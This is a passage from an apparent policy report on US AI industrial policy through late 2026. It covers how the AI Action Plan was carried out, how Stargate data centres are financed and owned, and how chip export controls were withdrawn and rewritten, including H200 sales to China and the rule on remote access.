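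Many other recommendations would make the government itself more capable. CAISI, the federal body that tests models, was to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Military and intelligence agencies were to help write standards for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. Agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers, gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects, and give access to frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit from them.

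The AI Action Plan recommended that the Defense Department seek agreements with cloud companies to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". Defense One reported that the plan granted this access, but the department would still have to negotiate the agreements.

The plan's sections on government adoption, defence, secure data centres, incident response and national security testing contain 20 recommendations, twice as many as the plan has for loosening rules. This count is a crude measure because it gives a hackathon the same weight as a review of every federal regulation, which matters more. Still, it suggests that the plan was not mainly about deregulation.

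But most of the new government capability would depend on companies. Testers would need the developers' cooperation, federal employees would use the developers' models, and the Pentagon would rely on the cloud companies' chips for computing in an emergency. If agencies carried out all 20 recommendations, the government would have much better access and information, but would possess little more of what it takes to build a frontier model.

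### What agencies had done by late 2026

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) is the best record of how the plan was carried out. The Washington think tank audited public evidence up to 27 August 2026 and found that agencies had completed seven of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and were working on another nine. The auditors could not verify the remaining 33. They counted a recommendation as completed if an agency had produced a public document or programme, even if the document or programme had not yet achieved anything.

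The table follows seven of the largest actions. The entry on exports runs to November 2026 and the others to late August.

| Action | What followed | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land for data centres | Energy Department selected four sites; its nuclear weapons agency chose a company to negotiate a lease at one of them | Sites selected; no completed data centre |
| Faster permits | Order of July 2025; two data-centre projects in a fast-track process | In use; no measured saving of time |
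| A larger electricity grid | About $1.9 billion on offer for better power lines | Money on offer; no new capacity on record |
| AI exports | Order of July 2025; 78 applications; first 33 packages selected | Packages selected; no financing on record |
| Testing by CAISI | Evaluations of three Chinese models | In use |
| Secure government computing | Draft security standard; a classified cloud for nuclear weapons work | Cloud in use; standard unfinished |
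| Emergency compute for the Pentagon | Nothing on record | Recommended |

The government was already working to open federal land to AI data centres before the plan. In January 2025, Biden ordered agencies to lease sites for them, in an order that Trump later revoked and replaced. The Energy Department had named 16 possible sites by April, three months before the plan. It later selected four, including Savannah River in South Carolina, where the contractor Amentum had won only the right to negotiate a lease by August 2026. Even if a lease is signed, the government would still own the land and the company would have to fund the chips.

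The two fast-track projects are an expansion by the data-centre company QTS in Richmond and a technology campus in Ohio. They use a process from a 2015 law that gives large projects a public timetable for their federal permits. The Wilson Center found no evidence yet that this process had sped up permits for data centres, though it blamed the general difficulty of building in America more than the administration.

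The grid money is the largest sum in the audit. The National Science Foundation is also putting $380 million into a network of automated laboratories, and the Labor Department announced about $50 million for retraining workers. The three sums total about $2.3 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly that much every day in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the $2.3 billion is for power lines, so little of it would go directly to AI developers. An order from federal energy regulators may help them more. It requires all six regional grid operators to justify or reform how they connect data centres and other large users.

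### The export programme

The export programme has moved furthest since August. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, which runs it, called for proposals in April 2026, about nine months after Trump's order. By July it had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials worried that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for the work.

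In November, the Chinese news service 财联社 reported that the Commerce Department had selected the first 33 AI export packages (*美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, 2026). Companies could apply again from 30 November, this time for specific opportunities abroad. Just before the announcement, Stan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration would name more than two dozen "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft (*Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, 2026). Anthropic's inclusion is striking because the Pentagon had moved to label it a supply chain risk nine months earlier.

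The International Trade Administration says a selected package may get diplomatic backing, federal financing and faster review of export licences, but it does not promise any of them. By late August two federal lenders had set up ways to finance AI exports, but the Wilson Center found no public commitment of money to any package.

It is also unclear how many of the sales depend on the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could become a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The large number of applications does not show otherwise, since a company has good reason to seek government backing for a sale it has already planned. A better test would be whether federal loans allow companies to build data centres that private lenders had refused to finance.

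If the programme works, companies will sell more chips and models, and will probably own or run many of the data centres. But the government will gain some power, because officials choose which packages to support and can set security requirements. Companies that want faster licences also have a reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department.

### Testing, secure computing and emergencies

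CAISI's three evaluations covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and the cyber abilities of Kimi K3. It did the Kimi K3 evaluation jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. The evaluations show that the government can test models that anyone can download. The Wilson Center could not tell from public records whether other agencies had used the results.

Agencies also got easier access to commercial models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, negotiated agreements with AI companies and set up a service that lets agencies use their models. Congress's auditors found that four agencies, including the GSA, were not systematically recording what they learned from buying AI. These purchases increase both the government's access and the companies' revenue.

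Progress on secure computing was slower. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a first draft of security advice for AI data centres. The nuclear weapons agency opened its first organisation-wide cloud for secret nuclear data, but has not published how much its staff use it. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered a roadmap for high-security computing, almost a year after his advisers had recommended building up such capacity.

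Emergency access to compute could matter more for the balance of power than anything else in the plan. In a war, an agreement with even one of the five largest owners of compute could give the Pentagon more compute than all known government machines combined. The Wilson Center mentions no such agreement, though one could exist in secret. Even without one, the government can give some of its orders a priority rating. An agreement would let officials and companies settle beforehand which chips the military could use, how quickly it would get them and whose work would stop.

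### How people read the plan

Companies praised the plan, and the White House collected their comments the next day in a release archived by The American Presidency Project. The chip designer Arm predicted that the plan would speed up data centre construction. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called it "quite strong" because it would remove obstacles and help people adopt AI.

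Journalists mostly described the plan as deregulation. Good Morning America (2025) said the administration hoped to achieve dominance through "sweeping deregulation". *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation* (Edwards, 2025) reported critics' complaint that the plan did Big Tech a big favour.

Policy specialists paid more attention to what the government would gain. The legal think tank LawAI welcomed better preparation for AI emergencies and stricter enforcement of chip export controls. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Washington defence think tank CNAS, Vivek Chilukuri praised the plan's support for academics' access to compute. He feared that without it, a few large companies could become gatekeepers to AI. He also suspected that the threat to withhold funds from states would grow as agencies found more uses for AI, because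 more of their money would count as AI-related.

The companies' optimism is hard to confirm. They built data centres faster after July 2025, but their spending had already been rising steeply, and the Wilson Center found no finished data centre or additional megawatt that it could attribute to the plan. GovCIO's *One Year Later* correctly reports that several recommendations had become working programmes, but those programmes had not had much effect on the supply of compute.

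The critics have a stronger case, though it rests more on laws than on money. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws built on one of the plan's recommendations, and a month later the Justice Department set up its task force to challenge those laws in court. Large companies are also well placed to benefit from the rest of the plan. INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026) counts four major technology companies among those the Commerce Department selected for the initiative, and the Wilson Center notes that small start-ups struggle with the government's slow purchasing. But these favours are worth little until a court strikes down a state law or a lender pays out a loan.

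The outcome of one recommendation suggests that the companies needed little help from the government. The plan recommended that agencies encourage a financial market in compute, so that start-ups and academics could buy it without signing long contracts. No federal market had appeared by August 2026, when Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to create their own ways of financing compute.

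In emphasizing the private sector, the White House was mostly describing the existing situation, because companies already owned most of the compute and made almost all the notable models. The plan offered them more land, permits and customers, but by late 2026 they had yet to turn most of these opportunities into chips or revenue.

The plan's recommendations on testing, defence and secure computing were public, and by August 2026 they had produced some evaluations, easier access to commercial models and a classified cloud, rather than a large growth in state capability. The government's more forceful steps mostly came later and went beyond the plan. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the White House had "veered" from the plan in responding to security problems. In June 2026 Trump asked companies for early access to their models,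 and his administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to one of Anthropic's models. In the plan, his advisers had recommended testing models in partnership with developers, but had not proposed that officials decide who could use them.

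## Stargate: who pays, who owns and what governments supply

On 21 January 2025, Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle joined him at the White House. The companies and their backers were to provide the money, although many headlines credited the president with the project.

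OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations. The partners called Stargate "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies", but the US government put in no money and got no shares or computing time. Trump offered to help with electricity, through emergency declarations if necessary.

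Stargate's first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) identifies MGX as an investment fund of the United Arab Emirates. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, set up MGX in 2024 with the Emirati AI company G42. OpenAI did not say how much MGX would invest. The UAE therefore had a stake in Stargate from the start through MGX, while the US government had none.

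It was also unclear how much of the money existed. Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI's, claimed within a day that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman denied it.

### What was running by November 2026

Stargate became a label for a group of separate deals. Oracle or SoftBank owns the chips, other companies develop most of the sites, and OpenAI uses every site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites in April 2026, with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity.

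Only the site in Abilene, Texas, was operating. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, judging by how long the earlier ones took. That would give the site about a million H100-equivalents, some 23 times as many as El Capitan, the US government's largest known AI machine. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter, and that the third and fourth buildings missed their March 2026 target.

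The other sites were at earlier stages. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer had promised the first building for late 2026, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* cites a state filing that gives February 2027, and allows another six months for installing and testing equipment. Satellite images in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* show two half-roofed buildings in July 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* found only groundwork as of March.

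The table gives power for computing equipment ("IT power"), excluding cooling and lighting. The costs are Epoch AI's estimates and include chips, except for Pike County's, which is a press estimate.

| Site | Chip owner | Planned IT power | Cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | $31 billion | Operating; Oracle has confirmed 618 MW |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | 1,400 MW | $53 billion | Under construction; due 2027–28 |
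| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 MW | $66 billion | Under construction; due end of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | 857 MW | $33 billion | Under construction; due end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle | 902 MW | $34 billion | Under construction; due end of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle | 988 MW | $37 billion | Under construction; due end of 2028 |
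| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Under 300 MW | No estimate | Some land cleared by April 2026 |
| Pike County, Ohio | Undisclosed | About 8,000 MW | Up to $500 billion | Leased in August 2026; not under construction |

Abilene's $31 billion is about 6% of the promised $500 billion. The site draws about 1.2 gigawatts including cooling, or 12% of the original 10-gigawatt commitment reported in Harlow's *OpenAI Plans to Build Data Center Near Ann Arbor*. Counting only the six buildings that Oracle has confirmed, Abilene's share is about 5% of the money and 9% of the power.

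The measures differ because Epoch AI's cost estimates are much lower than the companies'. Epoch AI puts the first six sites in the table at about $255 billion for roughly 9.3 gigawatts, including cooling, while the companies spoke of $500 billion for 10 gigawatts. The companies' figure may include items that Epoch AI leaves out, such as power plants or replacements for ageing chips.

Nearly half of the four years had passed by then. A low share at this stage does not mean the plan has failed, because a large site typically takes two years or more to go from cleared land to a gigawatt. But by Epoch AI's cautious estimates, four of the sites will finish on the last day of 2028, three weeks before the four years end, so almost any further delay would break the original promise.

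There is less public evidence about how much money the partners have raised. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025) relays a New York Times report that Oracle would finance the sites it was developing with OpenAI. SB Energy, the SoftBank company behind the Milam and Pike County sites, expects to spend $176 billion over about six years, nearly all on data centres. At the end of September 2026 it had $4.6 billion of debt and about $1 billion of cash it was free to spend, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026). It therefore still had to find most of the money for its sites.

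### If OpenAI could not pay

The New Mexico site involves a typical chain of companies. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists STACK Infrastructure, BorderPlex Digital and the investment firm Blue Owl as OpenAI's partners there, and STACK is developing the buildings. Oracle owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, and OpenAI has the right to use them.

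If OpenAI stopped paying after the site opened, whoever owned the land and buildings would keep them. Oracle would keep up to 5 million H100-equivalents, along with any debt it had taken on to buy them, and would need another customer before the chips lost much of their value. OpenAI would lose the compute but keep its model weights and researchers.

In Milam County, SB Energy owns the land and both buildings and leases them directly to an OpenAI affiliate for 15 years, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate*. The leases are "triple-net", meaning the tenant pays for property tax, insurance and upkeep as well as rent. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* lists SoftBank as the owner of the chips, although SB Energy now expects its customers to supply their own. If SoftBank does own them, an OpenAI default would leave SoftBank and its subsidiary SB Energy with the whole site.

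If OpenAI defaulted, another company might well take over the capacity. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan in early 2026, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site instead, so the capacity stayed in private hands. A replacement would be harder to find in a falling market, because other labs might be cutting back too.

Landlords also have limited protection if a tenant goes bankrupt. US law generally caps their claim for future rent at between one and three years' worth, even if the lease has 20 years to run. Anyone lending tens of billions of dollars for a building with a single tenant will therefore want a third party to share the risk.

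### The argument over a federal backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI briefly seemed to want the government to be that third party. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November that the company hoped for a federal "backstop" for chip financing. She said a government guarantee would lower borrowing costs and let OpenAI borrow more against the same hardware. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would have carried part of the risk while companies owned the chips.

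Friar retracted the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. That is a good argument if one lab fails because of its own mistakes, but it is weaker if investors lose confidence in all of them at once, since the labs depend on the same few owners of chips.

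Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. He also suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure, in which case they should get the benefits.

OpenAI was still interested in other kinds of help. On 27 October, just over a week before Friar spoke, it had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. The credit would have been worth about $11 billion if all of Abilene's estimated cost had qualified. Unlike a guarantee, a tax credit costs the government money even if the project succeeds.

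### Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus

Nine months later, Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's largest project, a campus in Pike County, Ohio. According to OpenAI (2026), SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI will start paying only as parts of the campus are completed. The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 and the final part in 2032. All the chips will be Nvidia's. OpenAI did not use the Stargate name in its announcement, though its earlier partnership with SB Energy was part of Stargate.

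SB Energy began as a developer of solar farms and had never operated a data centre. Its revenue was $177 million in the first nine months of 2026. It had a backlog of about $430 billion in data-centre business, nearly all of it rent that OpenAI would pay over the coming decades. SB Energy warned investors that it was "substantially dependent on OpenAI", according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026).

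In July 2026, Nvidia was in talks to guarantee a $250 billion loan for OpenAI's new data center campus in Ohio. The loan would have covered OpenAI's lease and some construction costs but not the chips, which could bring the total above $500 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus*, 2026). The final agreement, in August, was for up to $105 billion and covers only the first 4.25 gigawatts (Lilly, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, 2026). Nvidia can choose to cover another 3.78 gigawatts later. If it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor.

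Most of the reduction in the guarantee reflects the smaller capacity covered. If the $250 billion had been spread evenly over the full 8.03 gigawatts, about $132 billion would have gone to the first 4.25 gigawatts, so the guarantee fell by roughly a fifth per gigawatt. The comparison is rough because the two deals may not have covered the same costs.

If OpenAI abandoned the lease and SB Energy could find no other tenant, SB Energy would sell the site and Nvidia would cover any shortfall from the guaranteed value, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). For example, if the guaranteed value were $90 billion and the site sold for $50 billion, Nvidia would owe $40 billion.

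Nvidia takes this risk because it wants to sell the chips. It is also investing $3 billion in SB Energy, half to buy shares and half as an advance payment for more. OpenAI also has a financial interest in SB Energy, its landlord. OpenAI and SoftBank together invested $1 billion in the company in January 2026, and OpenAI (2026) announced at the same time that SB Energy would become a major customer for its models. SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for becoming its main tenant in Milam County. w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* reports that the warrants were worth $5.5 billion by June and that SB Energy treats them as a discount on OpenAI's rent.

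These links make the project easier to finance but concentrate the risk. If demand for AI fell sharply, OpenAI might struggle to pay its rent, SB Energy's shares would fall, and Nvidia would be asked to pay on its guarantee just as its chip sales were shrinking. The government might then come under pressure to rescue the project, even though it has promised nothing. Investors' demand for SB Energy's shares is still untested. The company filed to go public in September but was considering waiting until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

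### What governments supply

Governments contribute to Stargate and the Ohio campus in several ways, though few of them involve cash for data centres.

| Contribution | Government | Amount or extent |
|---|---|---|
| Equity in Stargate | United Arab Emirates, through MGX | Undisclosed |
| Gas power for Ohio | Japan, under a trade agreement with the United States | About $33 billion, awarded but not yet in place |
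| Land in Ohio | US Energy Department | Part of the campus, on lease |
| Permits in Ohio | US permitting council | Help in managing an Army Corps of Engineers permit |
| Tax relief in Ohio | Pike County | 15 years free of property tax per building, in exchange for payments; proposed |
| Diplomacy and publicity | White House and Commerce Department | No direct payment |

Sources disagree about whether the Ohio data centre is on federal or private land. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) places it on leased land at the department's Portsmouth Site, where the government used to enrich uranium. SB Energy's request for help with permits, *Portsmouth Data Center*, places it on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. The campus probably covers both, because OpenAI and REBusinessOnline's *OpenAI Signs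 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* describe it that way, and SB Energy was asking for help only with a permit for the private part.

SB Energy will own the data centre on either kind of land, but the Energy Department is the landlord on the federal part and can attach conditions to its lease. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* reports that Portsmouth was on the department's 2025 list of 16 possible sites. Newsday (2026) shows Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick with Son at a groundbreaking there in March 2026, but in November SB Energy still listed the campus as not under construction.

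Japanese public finance is due to pay for the power supply but apparently had not done so by September. Under the 2025 trade agreement, Japan promised up to $550 billion of investment in the United States, with support from its state-owned lender and export insurer. SB Energy told permitting officials that the Commerce Department had awarded the gas plants funding under the agreement. Oladimeji (2026), in *OpenAI in Early Talks for 10GW Data Center Lease in Ohio*, gives the amount as $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts. However, SB Energy said in a September filing, quoted by Latitude Media (2026), that the plants had not been financed or built.

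Latitude Media also reports that the US government will own the gas plants, which a different SoftBank affiliate is developing. The plants could matter more than the land, because nine-tenths of the campus needs new power plants and only the first 800 megawatts will mostly use existing grid equipment. If the government owned most of that new supply, it would have more leverage over OpenAI's largest site than it has over most data centres, though contracts would limit how it could use that leverage.

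Local tax relief may also be valuable. Pike County (2026) published proposed terms on 18 November that would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion if it completed all 17 buildings, including $120 million due by September 2029 whether or not any building was operating. With all the buildings running, the regular payments would total $92 million a year, the same as a 1% tax on $9.2 billion of property. The campus will cost many times $9.2 billion, although much of the cost is for chips and equipment that a property tax might not cover. County officials were still seeking public comments, and some of the other terms depended on talks with the state about sales tax.

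### How private, and how new?

Stargate's data centres are privately financed in the sense that they receive no American federal money. SB Energy told permitting officials that it expected no federal financing for its Ohio data centre, and Nvidia is providing the guarantee that OpenAI's finance chief had once hoped to get from the federal government. But the project does involve foreign state money, since the Emirates have a stake through MGX and Japan is due to pay for the Ohio power plants. Japan's $33 billion would be about 7% of a $500 billion campus, though the campus could not run at full size without that power.

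Stargate is weak evidence that Trump's policies moved capability toward firms, because it grew out of an existing plan. Builders began clearing land for the first two Abilene buildings, which make up a quarter of the site, in May 2024, eight months before the White House announcement. Work on the next two started in March 2025, so Stargate may have sped up or enlarged the later construction. At the end of 2025, Abilene supplied about 15% of the compute OpenAI was using.

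Other companies were building on the same scale without a presidential announcement. Abilene ranks third by power among the AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, behind Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis and the site in New Carlisle that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Abilene cost $31 billion, roughly what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

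Stargate has strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position within the industry. In 2024 OpenAI relied on Microsoft for compute, and by late 2026 it also had Oracle, SoftBank and SB Energy. It still doesn't own the compute it uses at these sites. If the first six sites in the table open as planned, Oracle and SoftBank will own nearly 18 million H100-equivalents there, almost as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025. That would be a large gain for private companies, but only about a million of those were running by November 2026.

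## Chip export rules withdrawn and rewritten

The US government can decide how large Stargate UAE, a Stargate-related project in Abu Dhabi, becomes because its chips need an export licence, unlike those at Stargate's sites in Texas. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued a rule that would have given officials similar power over AI data centres in most of the world. Trump's officials withdrew it four months later, to the relief of the chip companies, but by November 2026 the department was adding export controls again.

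### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025. Earlier restrictions had aimed mainly at China and at countries that might pass chips on to it, but this rule covered the whole world. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, with exceptions that depended mainly on where the buyer was based. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups of countries.

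| Group | Examples | Chip imports |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies | Britain, France, Japan, South Korea | No cap |
| About 120 other countries | India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Capped |
| Adversaries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Blocked |

A country in the middle group could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents in total from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the cap.

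Companies that wanted to build more could apply for a standing authorisation. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* outlines this authorisation, which extended an existing programme for trusted data centres. With it, an American company could build in middle-group countries without a licence for each shipment, but had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. A company based in a middle-group country could get up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. In return, operators had to meet American standards for physical security, network security and staff vetting, and report regularly to BIS.

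The rule would also have required developers to get a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are not public) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting order. It made exceptions for allied countries.

US officials would therefore have had legal control over how much AI compute about 120 countries had, who ran it, and where the leading labs kept copies of their best models. They would also have set legal limits on how much of their computing American cloud companies could move abroad.

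### Withdrawn in May 2025, repealed in November 2026

The rule took effect on publication, but according to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*, exporters had 120 days to comply with most of it and a year to comply with some of the security standards. The first compliance deadline was therefore 15 May 2025.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* says that BIS had only "initiated" the rescission. BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement rule but gave no date for either, and it told its enforcement officials not to enforce the existing rule in the meantime. The formal notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, eighteen months later,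 on 19 November 2026 (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026).

The rule remained in the regulations for those eighteen months. The decision not to enforce it was a promise that officials could withdraw with another announcement. An exporter who ignored the rule could cite that promise as a good defence, but was still exporting without a licence.

It was also unclear which older rules still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten some of them. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere. Some exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied, and on 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*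 (2026) says the guidance resolved an ambiguity left by the rollback. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* makes the same point in its title.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS's formal repeal removed most of the rule, including the controls on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of a provision that applies American export law to chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision, Washington would have much less power over chips made in Taiwan. Even without the weight controls, the government still had some power over models, since it had used export controls against some of Anthropic's in June 2026.

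### Selling chips to China for a share of the revenue

China was in the blocked group, so the withdrawal should have changed little for China. American policy on sales to China still changed direction several times.

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers, with a speed below the limits BIS set in 2023. In April 2025 officials told the company it would need a licence for the H20 anyway. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

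In July the administration changed its mind and promised licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Few sales followed, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025. If all of those were licensed sales to China, the government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

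On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. The H200 is as fast as the H100, has more memory, and is almost seven times as fast as the H20.

BIS put the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously refused such applications by default. Under the rule, they consider each one on its merits, but only if the exporter meets several conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The exporter must show, among other things, that the chips' combined computing power is no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. It must also confirm that the chips will not go to military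 users, and name any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register.

Under these conditions, officials learn a good deal about who uses the chips. The 50 percent limit also protects American buyers, who might otherwise wait longer for their orders.

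*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors not to expect revenue from China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

### Can the government charge for a licence?

The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied this strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour tax on exporters because it was based on the value of the cargo instead of the services the ships used. A payment of 15% of revenue is also based on value. The 2018 law behind American export controls also bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application.

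The administration could answer that the payment might count as part of a bargain rather than a tax, because Nvidia agreed to it. It could also answer that a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Shenzhen is not exported from an American state. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation to implement the 15% payment, and that such a payment could expose the company to lawsuits.

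The government found a legally safer way to collect its 25% charge on the H200. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes the charge as a tariff. The chips have to pass through the United States for testing, so the government can tax them as imports when they arrive from Taiwan, which the Constitution allows. A court might still decide that the charge is really an export tax, because chips that stay in American data centres are exempt. Nvidia had the best grounds for a lawsuit, but it had little reason to sue the department that decides its licences.

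In both cases the government received a share of the sales revenue but no chips. More importantly, a company could now get a restriction lifted by paying, which gives officials a reason to keep restrictions they could sell exceptions to.

### Renting chips across a border

A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still rent one in Malaysia. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to BIS's January 2009 advice that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls it a loophole and gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US officials suspect of selling such access to Chinese firms. In early November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned because of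 a scandal over the company's links with Megaspeed.

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of the loophole. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same score, so the rule covers projects well below that size.

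Morrison Foerster explains that operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among data centres that function as a single system. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

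Enforcement will be hard because an inspector can count the chips in a building but usually has to rely on the operator's records to find out who is using them from abroad. BIS therefore requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. All five were in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these countries if the government gets monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

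Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Control over chip exports seems to have moved away from BIS, which normally handles it, and closer to the White House.

### Chips for Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

Saudi Arabia and the UAE had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. The Diffusion Rule would have given them fixed allowances, and its withdrawal left them to negotiate.

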